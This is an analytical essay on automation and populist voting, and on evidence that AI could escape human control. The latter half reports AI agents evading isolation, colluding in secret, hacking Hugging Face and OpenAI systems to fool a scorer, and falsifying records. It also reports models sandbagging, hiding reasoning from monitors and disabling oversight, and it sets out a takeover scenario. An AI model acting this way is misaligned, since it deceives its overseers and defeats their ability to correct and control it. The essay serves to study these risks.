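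Suppose one voter would have had an even chance of a factory job (score 0.8) or a care job (score 0.2). Their weighted average score is 0.5. Another voter, with a 10 per cent chance of the factory job and a 90 per cent chance of the care job, has an average of 0.26. If the country's stock of robots grew by 20 per cent, multiplying each average by 0.2 gives exposures of 0.10 and 0.052. The gap between them is close to one standard deviation in the study.

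An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to automation made people 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party. This is a large effect relative to the baseline, which Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* gives as 4.8 per cent. The size of the effect depends partly on how occupations are scored. It fell to 1.3 points when Anelli and colleagues scored occupations by how much people working in them in 1997 expected new technology to reduce jobs.

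Firms buy more robots when the economy is growing, and voters may also be more likely to support mainstream parties then. Anelli and colleagues therefore used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, on the assumption that advances in robotics reach the same industries everywhere, regardless of domestic politics.

The instrument also does not rule out that less educated men in industrial regions favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In any one election, everyone in a country faces the same national growth in robots, so differences in measured exposure come from age, sex, education and region. Adjusting for occupational class, personal values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the estimate by about a quarter, but it remained clear.

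They also compared electoral districts by the industries in their regions, without using voters' personal characteristics. One standard deviation more exposure raised the radical right's share of the vote by 1.8 points, from an average of 5.7 per cent. This comparison may miss other differences between industrial districts and the rest, but the two methods have different weaknesses and both found an effect in the same direction.

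According to PsyPost, the researchers see robots as only one of several causes of these parties' rise. Stanig suspects that workers turned right partly because trade unions had declined. A region's overall vote could also move left even as its factory workers move right. Gallego and Kurer cite German research in which regions that adopted more technology lost routine jobs but gained more jobs in services and professional work, where people tend to hold progressive views.

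### Workers who keep threatened jobs

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study how technological change affects the politics of semi-skilled workers in routine jobs. The study concluded that fear of social decline, more than actual hardship, drives support for right-wing populists. That support faded once people left their routine jobs, whether they moved to something better or worse.

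Workers in Kurer's study who lost or left routine jobs tended to support the left but were 6 to 15 per cent more likely to abstain from voting, according to *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024). The electoral correction that Boix expects depends on displaced workers voting.

Workers who keep their jobs also greatly outnumber those who become unemployed. Jacobs and colleagues cite a British study in which 64.5 per cent of routine workers stayed in routine work throughout and only 3.4 per cent ended up unemployed, or about 19 people who might fear for their jobs for every one without work. A technology could therefore change an election before it put many people out of work.

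Abstention also affects how to read the robot studies, because Anelli and colleagues recorded which party people voted for and so left out non-voters. Suppose that greater exposure to robots lowers turnout among 1,000 people from 80 to 70 per cent, and raises the radical right's share of the vote from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent. The radical right gains about 15 votes, while the other parties together lose about 115. The turnout figures are invented, but they illustrate how mainstream parties could lose far more votes to abstention than the radical right gains.

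Other research suggests that fear of decline is often realistic. In *Who Is Left Behind?*, Ciccolini examined 23 elections in western Europe and found that the populist radical right did better among social classes whose economic position was falling relative to others. Clerks, for example, can lose ground even while their pay rises, if everyone else's rises faster. Häusermann (2019) likewise attributes the growth of right-wing populism to skilled and routine manufacturing workers, and argues that people in insecure service jobs mostly abstain.

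This may explain why studies of the welfare state seem to contradict each other. Gallego and Kurer report a comparison of several countries in which more generous early retirement and public services did not stop workers at risk of automation from voting for populists. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study in which rising unemployment had no effect on populist support where unemployment benefits were high. Benefits can help people who have lost their jobs while doing little for workers who still have jobs but expect them to be worth less in ten years.

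AI may not divide workers into the same two groups, those who keep their jobs and those who lose them. So far the clearest sign of displacement is that firms are hiring fewer young people for office jobs exposed to AI, and graduates who never get such a job belong to neither group. Gallego and Kurer mention a German study in which young people starting out in at-risk occupations were unusually likely to support the radical right. But those people had entered the occupation, so the study is only weak evidence about people who can't get in.

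### Whether AI repeats the pattern

Two studies of AI exposure and voting in Europe reach nearly opposite conclusions. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* uses data on 26 countries from the European Social Survey and measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the abilities described in AI patents. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. The study attributes this to declining political trust and to people blaming migration for the effects of AI.

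The study uses survey rounds from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT. AI had probably had little effect on most people's jobs by then, so there was little harm from it for people to blame on migrants. The exposed occupations may have been doing worse for other reasons, including older software.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines survey and experimental data from western Europe. It finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The proposed explanation is that they expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay, which would give them less reason to want higher taxes on people who earn more.

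The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different countries. Another reason may be that "exposure" includes both people whom AI helps and people whom it replaces. Suppose 70 per cent of exposed workers expect to gain, which makes them 1 point less likely to vote for the radical right, and 30 per cent expect to lose, which makes them 3 points more likely to. Average support rises by 0.2 points. If 80 per cent expect to gain and 20 per cent expect to lose, average support falls by 0.2 points, so a small change in workers' expectations would reverse the finding.

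In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz (2025) avoids this difficulty by using people's expectations about their own jobs. The data come from a survey that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran in 27 of its members in October and November 2022. Respondents said whether they thought a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace their job within five years. About a third thought so, and people with degrees were almost as worried as people without.

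Graduates who felt threatened were about 3 points more likely to support a populist right-wing party than graduates who didn't. They were also about 2 points less likely to support left-wing parties, though that could be chance. Feeling threatened made no clear difference to party support among people without degrees, which is surprising because the robot studies are mainly about them.

Knotz's result suggests that education may not protect mainstream parties from a backlash against AI. But if a third of graduates are 3 points more likely to support a party, its total support among graduates rises by only about 1 point. Respondents also answered the questions about jobs and parties at the same time, so some may have been pessimistic about their jobs because of their politics.

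### Belief in job losses and trust in democracy

People may lose faith in democracy because they believe AI destroys jobs, even if AI hasn't affected their own. A January 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested this with a large survey and two experiments.

The survey covered more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. The University of Vienna reports that the prevailing view in most of those countries was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were significantly less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust their government may expect any new technology to be used against them. According to ScienceBlog, the answers date from 2021, so they don't reflect what people have learned about AI since ChatGPT.

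The experiments are better evidence about cause. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom, and about as many in the United States, to read either that AI replaces jobs or that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs expressed less trust in democracy than the other group and were less willing to take part in politics about AI. But comparing the two groups can't show how much the first text lowered trust and how much the second raised it.

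Participants also gave their answers soon after reading a short text, so the effect may fade. The University of Vienna goes a little too far in describing the experiments as proof that the correlation is causal. The experiments prove that such a belief can lower trust, but not that it explains the differences found across Europe.

Warnings about AI do not always have much effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Voters might therefore become more cynical about democracy without asking for the policies that economists recommend.

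### AI as a political issue in 2026

Many people now dislike what they expect AI to do, but they have not divided sharply by party. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. They found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs, and substantial demand for government action. They also tracked whether people signed online petitions, which takes more effort than answering a survey question.

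In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If nervousness becomes a backlash, the backlash may be strongest in the countries that did most to build the present order.

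In the United States, AI threatens different places from those robots affected. Gallego and Kurer report that areas with more factory robots supported Donald Trump more in 2016. But 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, according to Brookings (2026), which attributes this pattern to the kinds of jobs people do there. Bloom and Makridis, in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8 per cent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5 per cent of Republicans. The gap disappeared when they compared people with similar education, industries and occupations.

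Displaced office workers in these counties might turn against whoever is in power, but they have less history of voting for the nationalist right. Antoniades and colleagues found that the governing Democrats made gains where firms adopted AI early. Those gains could reverse if employers began to cut jobs.

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, raising job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result does not show that voters were punishing Republicans over AI.

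According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour AI safety did well. Even where AI did affect votes, it is hard to know how much of the effect came from worry about jobs, because some voters may have been angry about electricity bills instead.

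### From votes to tariffs and treaties

Angry voters affect the global order only if governments change how they treat other countries. This link has the least evidence of any in the labour argument. Anelli and colleagues come closest to testing it in their 2019 paper, which sorts parties by economic policy and by their views on trade, the European Union and international cooperation. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots raised support for the protectionist right by 2.3 points. It reduced support for the pro-trade left and the liberal right by about 1.4 points each, while the protectionist left gained almost nothing.

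Exposed workers therefore moved towards parties that want less international cooperation. They may have chosen those parties for other reasons, since the parties usually also promise to cut immigration and restore a traditional way of life.

Studies of individual opinions give some support to the idea that workers blame foreigners for the effects of automation. Gallego and Kurer cite work by Nicole Wu, who found that people whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration but had the same views as others on spending on technology. In an experiment cited by Anelli and colleagues, people who had to plan layoffs proposed dismissing more immigrants when the cause was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

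Dani Rodrik and Rafael Di Tella found that people became more supportive of trade protection after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to new technology. These people may have seen tariffs as a way to bring jobs back whatever the cause of the losses, without mistakenly blaming trade. But the effect is not reliable, since an earlier experiment by Zhang found that information about automation did not change views on trade or immigration.

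People may be less likely to confuse AI with trade because they can see and use AI. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians conducted in November 2023. About 37.5 per cent of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce wages and hiring, and make products worse and more expensive. Another 33.5 per cent expected it to improve workers' skills and product quality, though many of them also expected less hiring. The rest were unsure or expected little change.

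The pessimists were more likely than the optimists to favour taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration. They were less likely to favour restricting trade, although the labour argument implies the opposite. Respondents could choose only three of ten policies, so pessimists may have preferred other options without opposing tariffs. Even so, the survey gives little reason to expect people who fear AI to demand protection against imports.

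American pessimists were more likely than optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020, while Canadian pessimists were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Borwein and colleagues think politicians can campaign against AI more directly than they did against earlier automation. If so, a backlash might lead to limits on AI at home and do less damage to trade than the reaction to factory job losses did.

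Governments could also compensate displaced workers and keep their borders open. Colantone argues, in a statement from Bocconi University, that compensation should be easier when the cause is robots rather than imports. Foreign competition can ruin a whole industrial district, but firms that buy robots tend to be growing, so governments can tax and share the income they produce. The same may be true of AI, although a government can tax those profits only if the firms earn them in its own country.

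A small increase in support for nationalist parties can change policy without putting them in power, because a coalition may need their votes or larger parties may copy their policies. In a close two-party election, a shift of a point or two can decide who governs. The United States is the clearest candidate for a case in which automation changed votes and then foreign policy. Areas with more robots favoured Trump in 2016, and he then raised tariffs and withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with 11 other countries. But many factory workers had also lost their jobs to competition from Chinese imports, and Trump had been calling for tariffs since the 1980s, so automation may have helped to elect him without being the source of his trade policy.

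## What evidence there is that AI could escape control

No AI system has yet taken a government, an army or an economy out of human control, so researchers cannot study such a loss in the way they studied how factory workers voted after decades of replacement by robots. They look instead for its preconditions: AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, detect when someone is testing them, and act against instructions.

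The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out three conditions for a severe loss of control. A system must be capable of undermining human control, tend to use that capability, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. For example, an AI with access to cloud computing might be able to start copies of itself, while a customer service chatbot could not.

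### The evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle the same targets, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Some cases have caused harm. A health care program that used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for illness rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because less had been spent on their care.

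Hadshar found much less evidence that systems learn goals that match the intended ones during training but depart from them later. The known examples were few, open to interpretation and harmless. No public example existed of an AI system seeking power in pursuit of a misaligned goal, so that part of the argument rested mostly on theory. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

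### Models that learn to please their grader

A good score does not reveal a model's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to tell whether a model aims to serve its developers or only to score well. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run.

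They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated program that scores a model during training) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

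The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. In their written reasoning, copies of the late version often explicitly based their choice on what the grader would reward.

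To test whether the late version was just better at absorbing documents, the team set different authorities against one another on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model sided more and more with the grader against users and developers, but its choices between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that training increased the grader's influence in particular.

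The saved versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The results also cover only a narrow set of coding tasks. The documents made the early version break fewer promises whichever preference they attributed to the grader, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. This makes the exact gaps uncertain. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to put its grader before its developers, but weaker evidence about how often finished models do so.

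Models can also make safety tests unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they now regularly recognise test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

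Developers often look for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. But when Anthropic examined the internal activity of another Claude model, it found signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour.

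### The international verdict

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described "modest advancement" towards the capabilities that loss of control would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems had become better at planning and at undermining oversight. It still concluded that current systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities and posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Some experts expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, while others considered human extinction plausible.

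The review's main reassurance was that no system could combine these capabilities reliably over a long period. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server, but outside the laboratory, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. When models misbehaved, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

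Part of this assessment soon became outdated. The review stated that AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months later, agents at OpenAI worked on joint projects for days, with new agents continuing the work of those whose runs had ended.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that the company had tried to isolate found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. No one had told them to attack either company. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected.

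METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications of what an agent had done.

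The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. A few refused to take part in the attack. Those that continued gained nothing, because most already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted. They were trying to defeat an extra check that OpenAI had not used.

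OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed it partly to misalignment. Its agents cheated for higher scores, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The company also blamed its own weak precautions. It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and staff who noticed some of the behaviour in late May had not recognised how serious it was. OpenAI paused part of its training and said in August that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold.

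METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the earlier misconduct during training or the later attack on OpenAI's network. They also had too much material to read themselves. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't think it deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this.

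The incident was unusually large, but not the only one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents gained unauthorised access or tried to hide what they had done. In 2023, Hadshar had found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. By 2026 there were some, at least in the limited sense that agents had gained unauthorised access because it helped them do something else. Without knowing how many times the companies ran their agents, we cannot tell from this count how common such incidents are.

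### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the strongest claims concern models that outsiders cannot test. Mills's November 2026 Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

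OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July incident supports that point, since OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

The report is good evidence that some people with unusual access to the models are seriously concerned, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because its sources are anonymous and describe tests that outsiders cannot check. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

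### From misconduct to states losing control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that people often assume that losing control of an AI system automatically leads to losing the ability to shape the world, without explaining how. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for days, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but both companies could still run their businesses and no government lost power.

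In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes how an incident of this kind might grow into a takeover. In her scenario, a group of agents first sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The group compromises the systems that monitor it, then recruits newer, more capable models. The company hands over more of its work to these models until the group effectively controls the company. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's AI, which would let the group seize power.

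The July incident is evidence only for the beginning of this sequence. The agents coordinated in secret and experimented with falsifying records, but they made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. Nobody has observed the later steps, which also depend on what governments choose to do. Cotra nevertheless says that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal judgement about how quickly the behaviour is getting worse, and the later steps may be much harder than the first.

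A sceptic can explain most of the evidence as ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI had rewarded cheating in earlier training, given persistent agents tasks that were often impossible, and left off its usual protections. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

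Laboratory results can look just as artificial. In one experiment, models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done, but researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins suspected a commercial motive for OpenAI's announcement, calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". METR's findings make it hard to dismiss the incident as publicity, whatever OpenAI's reasons for disclosing it.

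Those who are more worried accept that these were engineering faults but doubt that engineers are getting better at removing them. Developers have known about specification gaming since at least the boat race, and a decade later it has become far more elaborate. Hadshar had already cited a study in which, when developers specified a goal badly, more capable systems departed further from the intended one, sometimes very suddenly. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Training against misconduct can also teach models to evade monitoring instead of behaving better.

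Safeguards that nearly always work may also not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose that, without safeguards, 5 per cent of agents would attack outside systems, and that safeguards cut this a hundredfold. Of 20,000 agents, 10 would still try. In July, a single agent set up the main channel that about 1,200 agents eventually used, so a few failures could matter a great deal if other agents joined in.

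The two readings differ most over whether monitoring will keep up. Axios reports that Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to rely only on more secure testing environments, because agents with the same motives will get better at finding weaknesses. But OpenAI's monitors would have worked in July, and they can improve too. They work by reading the agents' reasoning, so if the claim that the newest models sometimes hide theirs is true, the July case is a poor guide to how well monitoring will work on later models.

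### Whether rivalry has weakened safety work

Theories of an AI race predict that competitors will neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies using AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards. Few documented cases of this exist, and most concern competition between companies rather than states.

The clearest link to rivalry between states comes from the US government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Donald Trump has also said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements show that leaders use the race to justify looser rules, but not that any company did less safety work as a result.

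Evidence from inside the companies mostly concerns commercial pressure. Mills reports that employees fear executives will choose profits over safety, which is a prediction rather than a documented decision. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that a company post on safety tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, OpenAI's standards may have weakened, but his complaint does not show that competition was the cause.

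The July incident is not a clear case either. OpenAI said it ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do, and did not mention pressure from rivals. But commercial secrecy limited what the public learned afterwards. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, to protect intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

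Companies have also made sacrifices for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind, and Anthropic also reported delays. Four competitors gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its May report. But OpenAI acted only after a serious failure, so its pause is weak evidence of what a company would do before one. Researchers could test the effect of competition more directly by comparing how long companies test a model when a rival is about to release one with how long they test at other times.

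### What would change the estimate

There would be more reason to worry if agents behaved as they did in July despite full safety training and all the usual safeguards, if they tried to deceive human investigators rather than an automated scorer, or if they carried on after their tasks had ended. Being unable to shut them down would be even more serious. OpenAI's engineers removed the agents' first message board in early July without understanding its significance, and agents built another within days.

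Better results from the same tests would be reassuring. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on finished models from several generations. If the grader's influence shrank as the models became more capable, the worrying interpretation would lose much of its support. Companies could also secretly plant examples of misconduct in their agents' records, including some in which the written reasoning looks innocent, and publish how many their monitors catch.

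Tests that find no misconduct can miss a low rate of it. If researchers watched 1,000 independent runs and saw no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that ran a million agents could have about 3,000 that misbehaved. The estimate would be even less reliable if the agents could tell which runs were tests.

None of these tests measure whether a state could recover from a failure. Governments could find out by switching off an AI system that a ministry relies on and recording whether officials can still do the work. If officials could do so year after year, the state would be less likely to lose control of its own affairs, even after a serious escape at an AI company.

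## How soon each danger could arrive

In 2019, Wright expected loss of control over AI to be the last of his three dangers to arrive. In 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for days, and some people who build AI now expect it to match human abilities within two or three years.

Wright expected about five years of pilot projects, based on the history of the internet. His family in London was online in the early 1990s, but companies such as Amazon took another decade or two to become huge. He was about right on driverless taxis, which still served only a few American cities in 2024. But surveillance was further along than he suggested, since Chinese police were already buying face-recognition AI on a large scale.

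The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. It also ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3 per cent, so the two figures evidently come from different ways of counting users or populations.

Wright's estimate that the singularity might come at "some point this century" was too broad to be very useful. His 2018 view that superintelligence was probably at least a couple of decades away is easier to test, and it now looks more doubtful. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if AI keeps improving predictably with more data and computing power, but adds that this is not certain.

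### Signs of a short wait

More capable AI could arrive sooner than past trends suggest if AI helps to build its own successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

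Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

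These differences greatly affect the expected dates. A milestone ten years away at the old pace would take about five years at twice that pace, but nine at 1.1 times and three and a half at 2.9 times. Any further acceleration would shorten these times.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

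Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding concerns tasks with a clear measure of success, which running a ministry or planning a research programme rarely has.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon. Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Demis Hassabis reportedly expects AGI within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a high bar. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work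 out general relativity. Both men know the technology unusually well, but they work for a company that benefits when investors and recruits believe AGI is close.

### Reasons to expect a longer one

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The company may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something that its figures don't measure.

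A laboratory can automate most of its programming without speeding up its research much. If programming takes 30 per cent of the time on a project and AI makes it instant, the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers must still choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. Larger gains depend on AI taking over some of that work too.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

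The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes could kill people. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform economies too.

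AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption and their claim that AI progress has strict "speed limits". Sales figures partly support this criticism. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Businesses are buying AI much faster than factories bought electric motors, but they may still take years to reorganise around it, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

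### What forecasts of dates are worth

Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved later, then earlier. In Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. A 2022 survey of AI researchers put a similar milestone at 2060. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate.

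The same 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. A machine that can do nearly every task should be able to do nearly every job, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that the question's wording affected the answers at least as much as any considered view of the future did.

Newer surveys cover events that researchers can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, begun in April 2026, in which people predicted when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

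The experts also expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. If task length kept doubling at that rate, about every seven months, AI would manage eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027. Their forecast of 2030 for such tasks therefore assumes that progress will slow considerably. By December 2026 the best public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps less than 80% of the time.

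Forecasters have a mixed record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. A different group did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that this group's median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

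Half of that second group expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their success at predicting benchmark scores supports this forecast only a little, because predicting next year's scores is much easier than knowing which score would amount to human-level ability. They also weren't typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals who worry about terrible outcomes.

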